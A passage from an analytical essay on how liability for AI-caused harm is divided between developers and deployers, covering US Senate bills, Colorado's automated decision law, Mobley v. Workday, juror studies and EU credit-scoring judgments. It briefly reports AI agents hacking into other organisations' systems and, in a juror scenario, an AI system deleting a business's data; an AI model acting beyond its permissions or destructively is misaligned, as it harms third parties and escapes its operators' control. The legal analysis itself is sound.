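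The bill also bars a developer from using its contract with a deployer to waive rights or "unreasonably" limit liability, and makes any such clause unenforceable. It does not define "unreasonably", and it does not clearly cover an indemnity, under which the vendor remains fully liable to the patient but the hospital reimburses the vendor. Colorado's new AI statute deals with some indemnities directly.

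The section on shared fault is poorly drafted. When developer and deployer both contributed to the harm, the bill makes them "jointly and severally liable", which would let the patient collect full damages from either, but it then limits each party's liability to the part of the harm that its own conduct caused. The sponsors' summary, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, omits that limit, which suggests that they meant to allow full recovery from either party.

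### One bad score under both bills

The table again uses the asthma patient's $100,000, with a jury that would put 60 per cent of the blame on the hospital, 30 on the vendor and 10 on the model company. In the second column, the error is instead one that no doctor could have recognised, such as a link between pneumonia and skin cancer. The table assumes that both developers meet the RISE Act's conditions and can pay, and that the patient can prove any claims the law allows against them.

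| Law | Doctor ignored a readable error | No doctor could have caught it |
|---|---|---|
| Relative fault, without either bill | Hospital $60,000, vendor $30,000, model company $10,000 | Vendor and model company $100,000 between them |
| RISE Act | Hospital $60,000 or $100,000, depending on the state | Nobody pays, and the patient bears $100,000 |
| AI LEAD Act | Vendor and model company up to $100,000; hospital can leave the federal case | Vendor and model company $100,000 between them |

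The first column gives a range for the RISE Act because the bill doesn't say whether a jury can assign a share of fault to an immune party, and states differ on this. If the jury can still assign 40 per cent to the two developers and each defendant owes only its own share, the patient collects only $60,000 of the $100,000. If it can't, or if the state has joint and several liability, the hospital may pay the full amount, with no recourse against the vendor whose model caused the mistake. The hospital would then pay $40,000 more for its doctor's carelessness because the vendor had published a model card the doctor may never have seen.

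The AI LEAD Act errs in the other direction. Even though the doctor ignored a plain warning on her screen, the hospital can still get out of the federal case. The vendor could argue that her carelessness was the real cause, but the bill has no rule for subtracting a careless deployer's share. It also has no rule for dividing the loss between the vendor and the model company, although both are developers.

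The patient could probably still sue the hospital for malpractice, because the dismissal rule applies to actions under the bill, and the bill overrides state law only where the two conflict. If courts agreed, the doctor would still have a reason to read the screen. This matters because, in the model of De Chiara and colleagues, experts check less when only the developer pays. The RISE Act has no similar provision to give an immune developer a reason to keep spending on reliability.

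Neither bill adopts the proposal that this comparison tests. The RISE Act protects developers without requiring an explanation, and under the AI LEAD Act, what the deployer understood mostly doesn't matter unless the deployer misused the system on purpose. Under both bills, a court would decide after the injury whether the information was good enough. The bills differ more in the developer's role in making the product safer. A developer can keep its immunity under the RISE Act by describing a fault, but under the AI LEAD Act it remains liable until it fixes the fault.

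### Chatbots as products and the autonomy defence

Until Congress acts, people injured by AI have to rely on existing law, and Hogan Lovells' *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks* finds little case law on claims against the developers of medical AI. One early obstacle was courts' reluctance to call software a product, though that reluctance is fading. Reed Smith's *AI Enters the Exam Room* explains that courts hesitated because software is intangible, companies often license it instead of selling it, and its faults look more like poor service than bad manufacturing.

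The best-known AI case is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, killed himself moments after exchanging messages with a chatbot on the Character.AI app. The defendants argued that the app was not a product and that the First Amendment protected its output. On 21 May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most of the case go ahead. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) reports that the court rejected the defendants' categorical argument about software and allowed a strict liability claim for defective design. The court treated the app as a product only for claims about defects in the app, not for claims about the ideas and expression in the chatbot's words.

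The ruling on Google matters more for dividing liability along a supply chain. Google did not make or distribute the app, but Garcia alleged that it had contributed technology and intellectual property to the app and supplied essential computing infrastructure. According to Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product*, the court held that if this was true, Google had "substantially participated in integrating its models" into the app and could be liable as the maker of a component part. Google told Law360 that it had not created, designed or managed any component of the app (*Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*).

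By the same logic, the patient in the hospital example might have a claim against the company that supplied the vendor's model, especially if that company's engineers had helped adapt it. A company that only sells access to a general model could reply that it took no part in the integration. It would then matter whether the model itself was defective.

*Garcia* is weak authority, however. The judge had to assume that the allegations were true, and *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, suggests that the new technology had confused her. The parties then settled, and JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court dismissed the case in January 2026, giving them 90 days to finalise the deal or reopen the case for good cause. The defendants also settled four other cases, according to Duffy's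 *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. Because of the settlement, no jury decided whether the app was defective or what share of the harm was Google's. The RISE Act would not have affected the case, because the boy used the chatbot directly rather than through a professional.

Since 1 January 2026, the California Legislature's *Civil Code section 1714.46* has barred defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from using the defence that the AI autonomously caused the harm. The legislature passed this law as AB 316 over the opposition of the technology trade group TechNet and the state Chamber of Commerce, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)*.

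The ban is narrow, and defendants may still present evidence about causation, what they could have foreseen, and the comparative fault of others. In a California court, the vendor could not blame the model for inventing the asthma rule by itself, but it could show the jury the line on the screen and blame the doctor for ignoring it. The doctor could blame the vendor's testing. AB 316 does not affect the blame form of the proposal, and it gives a developer no credit simply for supplying an explanation.

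### Where the bills stand, and newer proposals

Neither Senate bill has become law. Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) listed both only as introduced on 3 August 2026, and they will lapse if they have not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. The RISE Act's proposed starting date, 1 December 2025, has gone by.

More recent federal proposals mostly favor liability for developers. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) describes the Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft from March that would give both developers and deployers a duty of care to prevent foreseeable harm. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reported in September that Senate negotiators also wanted a duty of care for AI companies, in a draft that would override state AI laws. Such a law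 could override AB 316, depending on how broadly Congress defined the state laws it covered.

The latest bills respond to AI agents that hacked into other organisations' systems. *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reported on 1 October that Hawley and the Democratic senator Chris Murphy had introduced a bill to make developers and operators of agents liable for hacking. In Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026), Hawley says companies would be liable for reckless design and users for reckless deployment. The threshold for developers is similar in the RISE Act, which would remove their immunity if they were reckless. At a Senate hearing that week, the law professor Paul Ohm urged Congress to go further and make developers strictly liable.

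On 7 October, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that the bill would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. A person whose bank or hospital goes offline because of someone else's AI agent has no relationship with the developer or the user and never sees an explanation.

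Explanations could still matter as evidence in such cases. Marius Hobbhahn, who founded the evaluation group Apollo Research, recommended at the Senate hearing that companies preserve their agents' chains of thought. Those records might help show whether a user's instructions or the developer's training led an agent to break in, if they reflect the agent's actual reasoning closely enough to trust.

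## Colorado's law on dividing fault between developer and deployer

Derek Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used screening software from Workday, and that all of them rejected him. In February 2023 he sued Workday rather than the employers. *Mobley v. Workday* has become the leading US test of whether a developer can be liable for discrimination in a decision that its customer formally makes. Colorado has since passed a statute on how developers and deployers should share the loss.

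Mobley's claims are for disparate impact, meaning that a practice screens out people of a particular race, age or disability more often than others, even if nobody intended it. Federal discrimination laws bind employers and their agents. According to the law firm Epstein Becker Green, the court held in July 2024 that Workday could be an agent because Mobley alleged that employers had handed it the job of rejecting applicants, which they traditionally do themselves. Before ruling, the court asked whether anyone would be liable if a vendor knowingly sold employers a service that screened out everyone who had attended a historically Black college.

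The court also explained where a vendor's exposure stops. *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer's Own Settings* (Strydom, 2026) describes the court's example of an employer that uses a spreadsheet to remove every applicant over 40. The spreadsheet company is not the employer's agent, because its product takes no part in deciding whom to hire. In May 2025 the court let applicants aged 40 and over join a nationwide age claim, but left out anyone whom an employer had screened only on criteria the employer chose. The vendor's exposure thus depends on what its software did, so Workday would face the same claim whether its customers had a full explanation of each score or none.

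More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On 22 June 2026, Judge Rita Lin allowed claims under California law to proceed too. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that she held Workday's liability under that law rests on its own conduct, whether or not its customers are liable. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reported on 6 July that she had refused Workday an immediate appeal on the federal age claims. Those claims remain vulnerable because two federal appeals courts elsewhere have held that job applicants can't bring disparate impact claims under the age discrimination statute, according to HR Dive.

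No court has yet found that Workday's tools discriminate. On 10 November, Workday asked the judge to reject a class action and break up the group suing over age discrimination, and she will hear both requests on 9 March 2027. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports Workday's argument that applicants describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and at nearly 500 that had not. This alone is weak evidence for Workday, because most job applications end in rejection or silence.

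The applicants are also short of evidence. Their expert did not analyse age because the data they obtained contains no ages. In July the court found that Workday does not possess its customers' applicant data, which is stored in accounts that Workday may not freely open. Workday's bias tests of one feature are privileged because its lawyers selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. These tests may be the best record of what Workday knew, but the applicants and employers may never see them. Strydom warns employers that they can't count on a vendor's tests to defend their own decisions.

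*Mobley* also leaves open how a vendor and an employer would share an award. In *Northwest Airlines v. Transport Workers Union* (1981), the US Supreme Court held that an employer liable for discrimination under two federal statutes could not make unions contribute to the award, even if the unions shared the blame.

### What the developer must tell the deployer

Colorado's governor signed *Senate Bill 26-189* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026) on 14 May 2026, according to the official summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026). The law replaces a 2024 AI law that never took effect, and applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. It covers software that materially influences decisions about a person's access to education, work, housing, credit, insurance, health care or public services.

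Most of the act does not apply to hospitals (except as employers) or to FDA-regulated devices, so a hiring case illustrates it better than the pneumonia case. Suppose a Denver employer buys a screening tool from a vendor, and the tool has learned to give lower scores to people who graduated long ago. A well-qualified 58-year-old woman gets a low score, and a recruiter sees it and rejects her.

Under section 6-1-1702, the vendor must give the employer:

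- the tool's intended uses and its known harmful or inappropriate uses;
- the categories of training data, so far as the vendor knows them;
- the tool's known limitations, including circumstances in which nobody should use it;
- instructions for using the tool, monitoring it and having a person review its results;
- any other information the employer reasonably needs for the notices it owes to rejected applicants.

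The vendor must also announce material updates within a reasonable time and keep records, such as version numbers and change logs, for three years. The act does not expressly require the vendor to keep a working copy of each version so it can be rerun.

This documentation need not include error rates or test results. As under the RISE Act, a vendor that never tested for a limitation has no known limitation to disclose. The vendor may also withhold trade secrets and information that other laws protect from disclosure. A vendor whose lawyers run its bias tests, as Workday's did, might try to withhold the results as legally privileged. But privilege normally protects communications between lawyers and clients, not the underlying fact that a tool marks down older people.

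An explanation becomes relevant only after the rejection, when the applicant can request a human review. The employer must offer one as far as is commercially reasonable. Section 6-1-1701 requires a trained reviewer who can change the decision and does not default to the tool's output. The reviewer must have enough information to understand "the principal factors used to generate the output", but need not be given source code or trade secrets. In the example, the applicant's graduation date would be one of these factors.

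This is close to the kind of explanation that the proposal relies on, but it goes to the reviewer and not to the recruiter who made the first decision. Even the reviewer may not receive it, because the act requires the vendor to supply instructions for the review and information for the employer's notices, but does not expressly require it to supply the principal factors. An employer could therefore owe its reviewer factors that its vendor can refuse to provide. The act also does not require anyone to check that the factors are faithful.

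Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, and until 2030 he must usually give a company 60 days to correct a violation if correction is possible. The applicant can't sue over the vendor's missing documentation, but she can still sue for discrimination.

### Relative fault and void indemnities

Section 6-1-1707 divides fault between developers and deployers in claims under Colorado's anti-discrimination laws, "based on their relative fault for the violation". It creates no new joint and several liability, so each owes only its own share unless existing law makes it liable for more.

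The vendor is liable under the section only if its tool materially influenced the decision and the employer used the tool in a way the vendor had intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured or contracted for. This long list helps applicants because a vendor can't avoid liability by writing a narrow manual if its sales staff advertised the tool for the use that went wrong.

Companies that supply general-purpose models have more ways to fall outside the act. A company is not a developer under the act if it has no actual knowledge that someone has built its component into a decision tool. A chatbot can also fall outside the act if its terms of use forbid using it for such decisions and nobody markets, configures or intends it for them. If a recruiter still pastes résumés into such a chatbot and asks it to rank them, the employer will probably face any resulting claim alone.

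The section also voids any contract term that makes one party cover damages for the other's own discrimination. This rule is clearer than the AI LEAD Act's ban on "unreasonably" limiting liability by contract.

The developer's documentation can affect whether this ban applies. The ban does not apply to the vendor if the employer used the tool in an unintended way and the vendor had met its duties under section 6-1-1702. The vendor's protection from liability for unintended uses does not depend on meeting those duties.

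| How the employer used the tool | Did the vendor meet its documentation duties? | Is the vendor liable under the section? | Can a contract make the employer cover the vendor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| As intended | Yes or no | Yes, for its own share | No |
| In an unintended way | Yes | No | Yes |
| In an unintended way | No | No | No |

Good documentation benefits the vendor very little here. In the one case where the indemnity becomes valid, the vendor already owes no damages under the section, so the indemnity covers little beyond the cost of defending the lawsuit. A vendor whose tool discriminates in ordinary use gets no relief for documenting it well.

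A neighbouring provision, which is harder to follow, preserves the employer's liability for its own acts, including unintended uses, "if the developer" met its documentation duties. An employer whose vendor sent no documents might argue that the section limits its liability. If that argument succeeded, the applicant could not recover from anyone under the section for an unintended use, because the vendor is not liable for those either. Courts will probably reject this reading, because the act elsewhere leaves existing rights and remedies intact.

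The employer's knowledge is more likely to matter in the ordinary division of fault. The act does not define relative fault, so a court could well consider whether the recruiter saw the reasons for a score and ignored them. Doing so would apply the blame form of the proposal, without a safe harbour.

### Dividing a $100,000 award

Suppose the applicant wins $100,000, and the employer is 70 per cent at fault and the vendor 30 per cent. The tool was doing what the vendor sold it to do. The table covers the case where existing law does not make either company liable for the other's share.

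| Situation | Employer pays | Vendor pays | Applicant receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both are solvent | $70,000 | $30,000 | $100,000 |
| The employer is insolvent | $0 | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| The vendor is insolvent | $70,000 | $0 | $70,000 |
| Both are solvent, and the employer has promised to indemnify the vendor | $70,000 | $30,000 | $100,000 |
| The same promise, if it were enforceable | $100,000 | $0 | $100,000 |

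Without joint and several liability, the applicant bears the shortfall, which is $70,000 if the employer has failed.

An explanation can make that shortfall worse. Suppose the recruiter's screen had shown the line "graduated over 30 years ago: lowers score", and that without it the court would have split the fault equally. The line reduces the vendor's share of the damages from $50,000 to $30,000. If the employer is solvent, the applicant still receives the full $100,000. If the employer is insolvent, she receives only $30,000, so she loses $20,000 because of a warning that she never saw and could not have acted on.

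The ban on indemnities stops the vendor from passing its $30,000 to the employer, which preserves part of the vendor's incentive to test the tool on older applicants. The ban would also void a promise by the vendor to cover the employer's $70,000, which an employer with doubts about an opaque tool might have asked for. The act lets both companies insure themselves, and the vendor can try to recover the cost of its insurance through its price.

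Suppose instead that the employer had used the tool to choose whom to lay off, and that the vendor had never intended, advertised or otherwise provided for this use. The vendor would owe no damages under the section. It could also recover its legal fees, say $40,000, under the indemnity, but only if it had supplied the required documentation.

### The draft rules and the xAI lawsuit

The Colorado Attorney General's Office has to adopt rules before 1 January 2027. It published a draft on 11 August 2026 and a revised one on 6 October, and held a hearing on 26 October.

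The August draft gave explanations a much larger role than the statute does. An employer's notice to a rejected applicant would have to include the principal reasons for the outcome (Colorado Department of Law, 2026). MultiState's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act* adds that a general reference to "internal policies" would not be enough. The law firm Fisher Phillips concluded that employers could not use a tool for Colorado employment decisions if its vendor could not give the principal reasons for an individual output.

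Such a rule would largely close the gap in the statute, because the vendor already has to supply what the employer needs for its notices. It would also give vendors a stronger reason to explain their outputs than section 6-1-1707 does, because a vendor that could not explain a score would lose the sale. Vendors that could explain their scores would still be liable for their share of any discrimination. As with the FDA's guidance, though, an unfaithful list might be enough to comply.

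Seyfarth, another law firm, reports that the August draft called for a reviewer who, where feasible, is independent of the original decision-maker and able to judge the case without the tool's help. This is a sensible precaution against automation bias. The draft also extended duties to "midstream" developers, according to Byte Back (2026). The attorney general had asked for advice on arrangements with several vendors, which Ogletree describes as typical in employment but not explicitly covered by the act.

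Business groups object most strongly to a presumption in the October draft. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), written for the US Chamber of Commerce, explains that the draft presumes an output materially influenced a decision if the output concerned the person, the decision-maker reviewed it, and the decision was consistent with it. An employer could rebut the presumption by showing, for example, that the recruiter had independently reviewed substantial information. Crenshaw objects that the presumption confuses correlation with causation and would apply to a recruiter who reached the same conclusion independently.

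The objection is logically sound. But a rejected applicant cannot find out how the recruiter reached her conclusion, and the employer can keep records of it, so it is reasonable to make the employer produce them. The presumption could also matter to the vendor, because section 6-1-1707 makes the vendor liable only if its tool materially influenced the decision. It is less clear that a court would apply the attorney general's presumption in a private discrimination case.

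The Chamber also opposes naming each source of personal data and disclosing final scores, which it fears would help people reverse-engineer a model. It wants at least twelve months to comply after the final rules appear. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that technology and banking groups raised similar complaints about timing at the hearing and warned of conflicts with existing laws. Consumer groups think the rules are too weak. Kara Williams of the EPIC privacy group testified that many of the rules would let deployers keep avoiding responsibility for the harm they cause.

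xAI sued in April 2026 over the 2024 law that this act replaced. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, wrote that enforcement was "currently suspended" after the suit. That description seems unreliable for the new act, because its duties had not yet begun. On 20 November, Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, still gave 1 January 2027 as the compliance date. As of early December 2026, neither the documentation duties nor the rules on fault therefore apply to any decision. The few provisions already in force mostly concern rule-making.

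### How mock jurors divide the blame

The results of a relative-fault rule depend on the percentages that people choose. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied those choices in November with 199 Americans recruited online. Each participant judged two of four imagined cases involving generative AI, such as a system that deleted a business's data. They divided the fault among the victim, the user who prompted the system, the deployer and the AI system itself. The researchers then told them that an AI system cannot legally be at fault and asked them to divide the fault again.

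Nguyen and colleagues use "deployer" to mean the company that offers the system to users, as Microsoft did with a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4. Their deployer is closer to the vendor in the hiring example than to the employer. The company that built the underlying model does not appear as a separate party.

About 36 per cent of participants blamed the AI system in at least one case. Three of them began with identical figures in a case about a leaked manuscript, but reassigned the system's 15 per cent quite differently:

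| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three, at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| One participant's revision | 10% | 55% | 35% | |
| Another's | 12% | 47% | 41% | |
| A third's | 25% | 30% | 45% | |

The participant who chose 55 per cent held the company responsible for its AI system and added the AI's blame to the company's share. The participant who chose 47 per cent increased everyone's share proportionally. The participant who chose 30 per cent reduced the company's share, even though the AI's blame had to be reassigned to someone.

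In 71 of the 97 responses that had blamed the AI, some of the blame moved to the victim or the user. Much of this shift was simple scaling, but in 26 of 95 responses (27 per cent) the victim or user ended up with more blame than scaling would have given them. These numbers are small, and the participants read short descriptions on their own instead of hearing evidence and deliberating. Still, the results suggest that a company may gain if jurors think of its AI as an independent actor. The company's share stays lower while jurors assign some of the blame to the AI, and part of that blame may never return to the company.

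The participants' division of fault did tend to follow their answers about whether each party had caused the harm, had an obligation to prevent it and was able to prevent it. When the answers ranked one party above another on these points, the higher-ranked party received at least as much fault 84 per cent of the time, compared with about 58 per cent if the shares were shuffled at random. A list of reasons on a recruiter's screen might make her seem better able to prevent the harm and so raise the employer's share, but the experiment did not test this.

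Nguyen and colleagues left the developer out of their experiment because two companies can settle their shares of liability by contract. That is true of most commercial deals, but Colorado voids such terms for discrimination damages, so a court there may have to choose the percentages that the experiment didn't cover. Nguyen and colleagues also cite earlier research by Lima and others, in which people held both developers and users responsible for harm caused by machines but expected developers to pay more.

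In the last stage of the experiment, participants saw how their percentages would change what each party paid, but they rarely responded by moving a party across a legal threshold. Nguyen and colleagues infer that states could impose joint and several liability on those who deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care, with little risk that jurors would distort their findings to avoid it. In the Denver example, that rule could let the applicant collect $100,000 instead of $30,000 from a careless vendor if the employer were insolvent.

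A radiology experiment comes closer to the case of a professional who ignores a warning. Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025), in NEJM AI, asked mock jurors whether a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a cancer was liable. More jurors sided with the patient when an AI system had flagged the abnormality than when the AI had missed it too. Telling jurors how often the AI raised false alarms tended to make them more lenient toward the radiologist. A flag gives no reasons, so jurors may well treat a professional as warned even when the system has not explained its output.

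Neither experiment varied the quality of an explanation, which is the variable that matters most for the blame form of the proposal. A suitable test would give jurors three versions of the Denver case and ask them to divide the fault between the employer and the vendor. The recruiter would see only a score in the first version, a score with the line about graduation dates in the second, and a score with a long list of irrelevant factors in the third. Comparing the last two versions would show whether vendors can reduce their share of the fault by padding their explanations.

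## Credit scores: explaining a decision made with another company's model

Colorado's draft rules would make an employer tell a rejected applicant the principal reasons for the rejection. American lenders have had to give applicants much the same explanation since the 1970s, under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B. Lenders often base these decisions on a score that another company calculated, so regulators have already had to deal with deployers who can't explain a developer's model.

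### Reasons for refusing a loan

A lender that refuses an application must notify the applicant, generally within 30 days, and either give its reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Regulation B, as quoted in Bankers Compliance's *CFPB Issues Adverse Action Circular*, requires the lender to be specific and to indicate its principal reasons. A lender can't simply cite its "internal standards or policies" or say that the applicant's score was too low. Under the regulation's official commentary, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored, even if the applicant can't see what a factor, such as the age of her car, has to do with repaying a loan.

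The letter usually draws on reason codes, short standard phrases linked to the factors in a score. In a traditional scorecard, an applicant earns points for each factor, and the lender refuses her if the total falls below a pass mark. If the pass mark is 205, for example, an applicant who scores 160 is refused. To select the reasons, the lender compares her points on each factor with an average and reports the largest shortfalls. The commentary accepts the average for either people who scored at or just above the pass mark or all applicants.

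| Factor | Her points | Average near the pass mark (shortfall) | Average of all applicants (shortfall) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of credit history | 20 | 45 (25) | 50 (30) |
| Card balances | 40 | 50 (10) | 80 (40) |
| Recent credit applications | 25 | 45 (20) | 45 (20) |
| Payment record | 75 | 70 (none) | 80 (5) |
| Total | 160 | 210 | 255 |

If the letter gives two reasons, they are a short credit history and too many recent applications under the first comparison, and high card balances and a short credit history under the second. Both letters are lawful, but they would lead her to fix different problems.

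A machine-learning model may not assign points to each factor for the lender to compare. The lender then has to estimate how much each factor mattered, often with post-hoc methods that can give different estimates for the same refusal.

### When the lender can't understand the model

In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (May 2022), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, concluded that lenders must give specific reasons for adverse credit decisions. It is no defence that an opaque algorithm prevents them from identifying those reasons accurately. The agency also warned that lenders using post-hoc explanations must be able to validate them, which may be impossible with some models. Goodwin's *CFPB Says Creditors Must Provide Reasons For Taking Adverse Action* (2022) notes that even the developers may not fully understand such models.

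The CFPB thought this demand was reasonable. Orrick's *CFPB reminds creditors of ECOA adverse action notice requirements* (2022) quotes the agency's observation that law-abiding companies had long used advanced computation and still given their reasons. That is good evidence that companies can explain decisions made with scorecards, but weaker evidence that they can explain those made with models that have thousands of interacting inputs.

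A second circular, in September 2023, dealt with the sample form that accompanies Regulation B. A lender can't tick the closest reason on the form if the real one isn't listed. If a model rejects an applicant because of her profession, for example, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be an adequate reason.

The CFPB withdrew both circulars and 65 other documents on 12 May 2025, as its list of *Withdrawn Guidance* shows. America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB* quotes the agency's statement that the withdrawal was "not necessarily final", but that the agency should not enforce or rely on the documents in the meantime. According to the National Consumer Law Center's *Consumer Financial Protection Act*, the CFPB did not question any document's content or conclusions in the notice.

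The circulars only interpreted the law, so their withdrawal left the statute, Regulation B and the official commentary in place. A lender still has to give specific and accurate reasons. It may now face less risk of enforcement by the CFPB, but an applicant can still sue.

A lender that doesn't understand a vendor's model still has the same duty to explain its credit decisions. Regulation B excuses some inadvertent errors, which it defines as mechanical, electronic or clerical errors that happen despite reasonable precautions. A printing fault that swapped two reason codes might qualify, but buying a model that nobody can interpret probably wouldn't.

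This need not contradict the blame form of the proposal, under which a deployer with a poor explanation is less at fault. The lender can avoid breaking the rule by choosing another model, even if nobody at the bank could ever understand this one. The same reasoning would support holding a hospital responsible for buying a system it can't account for, but not blaming a doctor for an error hidden inside that system.

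The vendor normally owes the applicant nothing under these rules because it is not a creditor. Its incentive to explain its scores is commercial, since a lender that needs reasons should refuse to buy a score without them. But the lender needs a letter that looks adequate. A plausible but false reason code works as well for that as a true one, and the applicant is unlikely to discover that it is false.

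### SCHUFA and the meaning of a decision

In the European Union, the duty to explain can fall on the company that calculated the score. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally forbids decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It makes exceptions when the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or a law with suitable safeguards authorises it. Under Article 15, the person can then demand "meaningful information about the logic involved" from the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process the personal data.

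In July 2018, a German woman identified in court as OQ applied to TeamBank for a 5,000-euro loan. PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers* reports that SCHUFA, the country's dominant credit agency, sent the bank a score of 85.96 per cent. TeamBank classed the score as "significantly increased to high risk" and refused the loan, although SCHUFA had no record of payment problems.

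SCHUFA told OQ her score and outlined its methods in broad terms. It refused to disclose the factors and their weights, citing trade secrecy, and said that its customers made the actual decisions. The data protection authority in the state of Hesse rejected her complaint. She appealed to a court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) whether calculating the score could itself be an automated decision.

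In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the *SCHUFA* case, the CJEU held that producing a credit score could itself count as an automated decision under the GDPR if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. The Wiesbaden court had found that banks refused consumer loans in almost all cases where the score was too low. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, applicants would be unable to get an explanation from either company, because SCHUFA would have no duty to disclose the information it held and the bank, even if it had a duty to explain, generally would not have that information.

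The judgment thus puts the duty on the company that can carry it out. But as Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, the score counted as a decision because of a factual finding about how banks used it. The same score could therefore be a decision at a bank that uses it as a cut-off, but only evidence at a bank that weighs it against income and savings.

SCHUFA also calculates its scores itself, from data it holds. A vendor that only licenses software for a bank to run on the bank's own data may not be a controller, and it is not clear that the judgment would apply to it. The vendor in the hospital example could be in that position.

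### What Dun & Bradstreet had to explain

In the second case, a mobile phone operator in Austria refused a woman identified as CK a contract costing 10 euros a month after Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment found her credit inadequate. Yet the information Dun & Bradstreet later sent her suggested that her credit was very good. The company told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting".

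An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the company had broken the GDPR by not giving her meaningful information or properly justifying its refusal. The Vienna city authorities then declined to enforce the ruling, although the company had told her nothing more. She went back to court, where an expert recommended disclosing her data, the formula, the value given to each factor and the ranges that received the same value. To let her check this information, the expert also recommended giving her a list of scores produced by the same formula over a year.

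The Vienna court asked the CJEU how much an explanation must contain and what happens if part of it is secret. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that CK could demand an account of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a concise and intelligible form, which neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would provide. The complexity of the calculation did not excuse a failure to explain it. The CJEU suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. The company would also have to explain any difference between the result it sent her and the one behind the refusal.

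The words "actually applied" and the American commentary's reference to factors actually scored both come close to requiring faithful explanations. The European judgment is stronger because it gives an outsider access to the evidence. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the applicant may see. Austria could not keep its rule that generally denied access whenever disclosure would compromise a trade secret.

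The CJEU required disclosure to the authority or court so that it could balance the competing interests. An authority that has the formula could also check whether the explanation matches it, which an applicant cannot do from a short letter. The CJEU did not prescribe such a check, so whether it happens depends largely on whether the authority has the staff and the inclination to do it.

### How national courts have applied the judgments

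The Wiesbaden court decided OQ's case on 19 November 2025. PPC Land reports that SCHUFA must identify the data it used, rank the factors by influence and explain how changes would alter the score, but can keep its formulas and comparison groups secret. The data protection authority must take action against SCHUFA but can choose how. The court gave permission to appeal.

TeamBank argued that the score was only one of many considerations. The court still found TeamBank's reliance on the score strong enough, partly because it had developed a special scoring model for these loans that drew on its own record of defaults. The deployer had therefore helped shape the model it relied on, which makes it harder to treat the two companies' contributions as separate.

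Other courts have disagreed about how applicants should prove that a lender relied on the score. PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions* describes an April 2025 judgment in which a Bayreuth court presumed the score was decisive unless SCHUFA showed otherwise. Higher regional courts in Nuremberg and Munich required specific evidence about the individual refusal. The regional court LG München II (2025) found no automated decision in the case before it and also accepted SCHUFA's trade secrecy claim.

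Germany's Federal Court of Justice took up the issue on 21 October 2026. ntv's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026) reports that four cases must go back to Dresden for a new hearing. According to Nicolas's *SCHUFA-Urteil* (2026), the test is whether the company's decision about a contract depends decisively on the score. Austria's Supreme Administrative Court (Verwaltungsgerichtshof, 2026) had already annulled a lower court's ruling in a similar dispute in June, after a company appealed.

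Some critics think the German rulings matter well beyond SCHUFA's old scores. Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* ("Transparency only when it hurts"), calls them a dangerous turning point. A strict burden of proof would be hard on applicants, who can't see how a bank reached its decision. Bayreuth's presumption is fairer, as is the one in Colorado's October draft, because only the companies can keep records. Under Bayreuth's presumption, SCHUFA has to prove something about its customers' behaviour, but it could require them by contract to provide that information.

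SCHUFA has replaced its main score, a change that Huertas dates to 17 March 2026 in *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms*. PPC Land reports that the new system uses 12 criteria, chosen from more than 250 possible factors, and published points that let people calculate their own scores. An explanation taken directly from these points is faithful because the points are the model. The Wiesbaden court cited the planned change when it rejected SCHUFA's secrecy argument, since a company about to publish its scoring rules could hardly show that it needed to keep them secret.

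### Who has an incentive to ask for explanations

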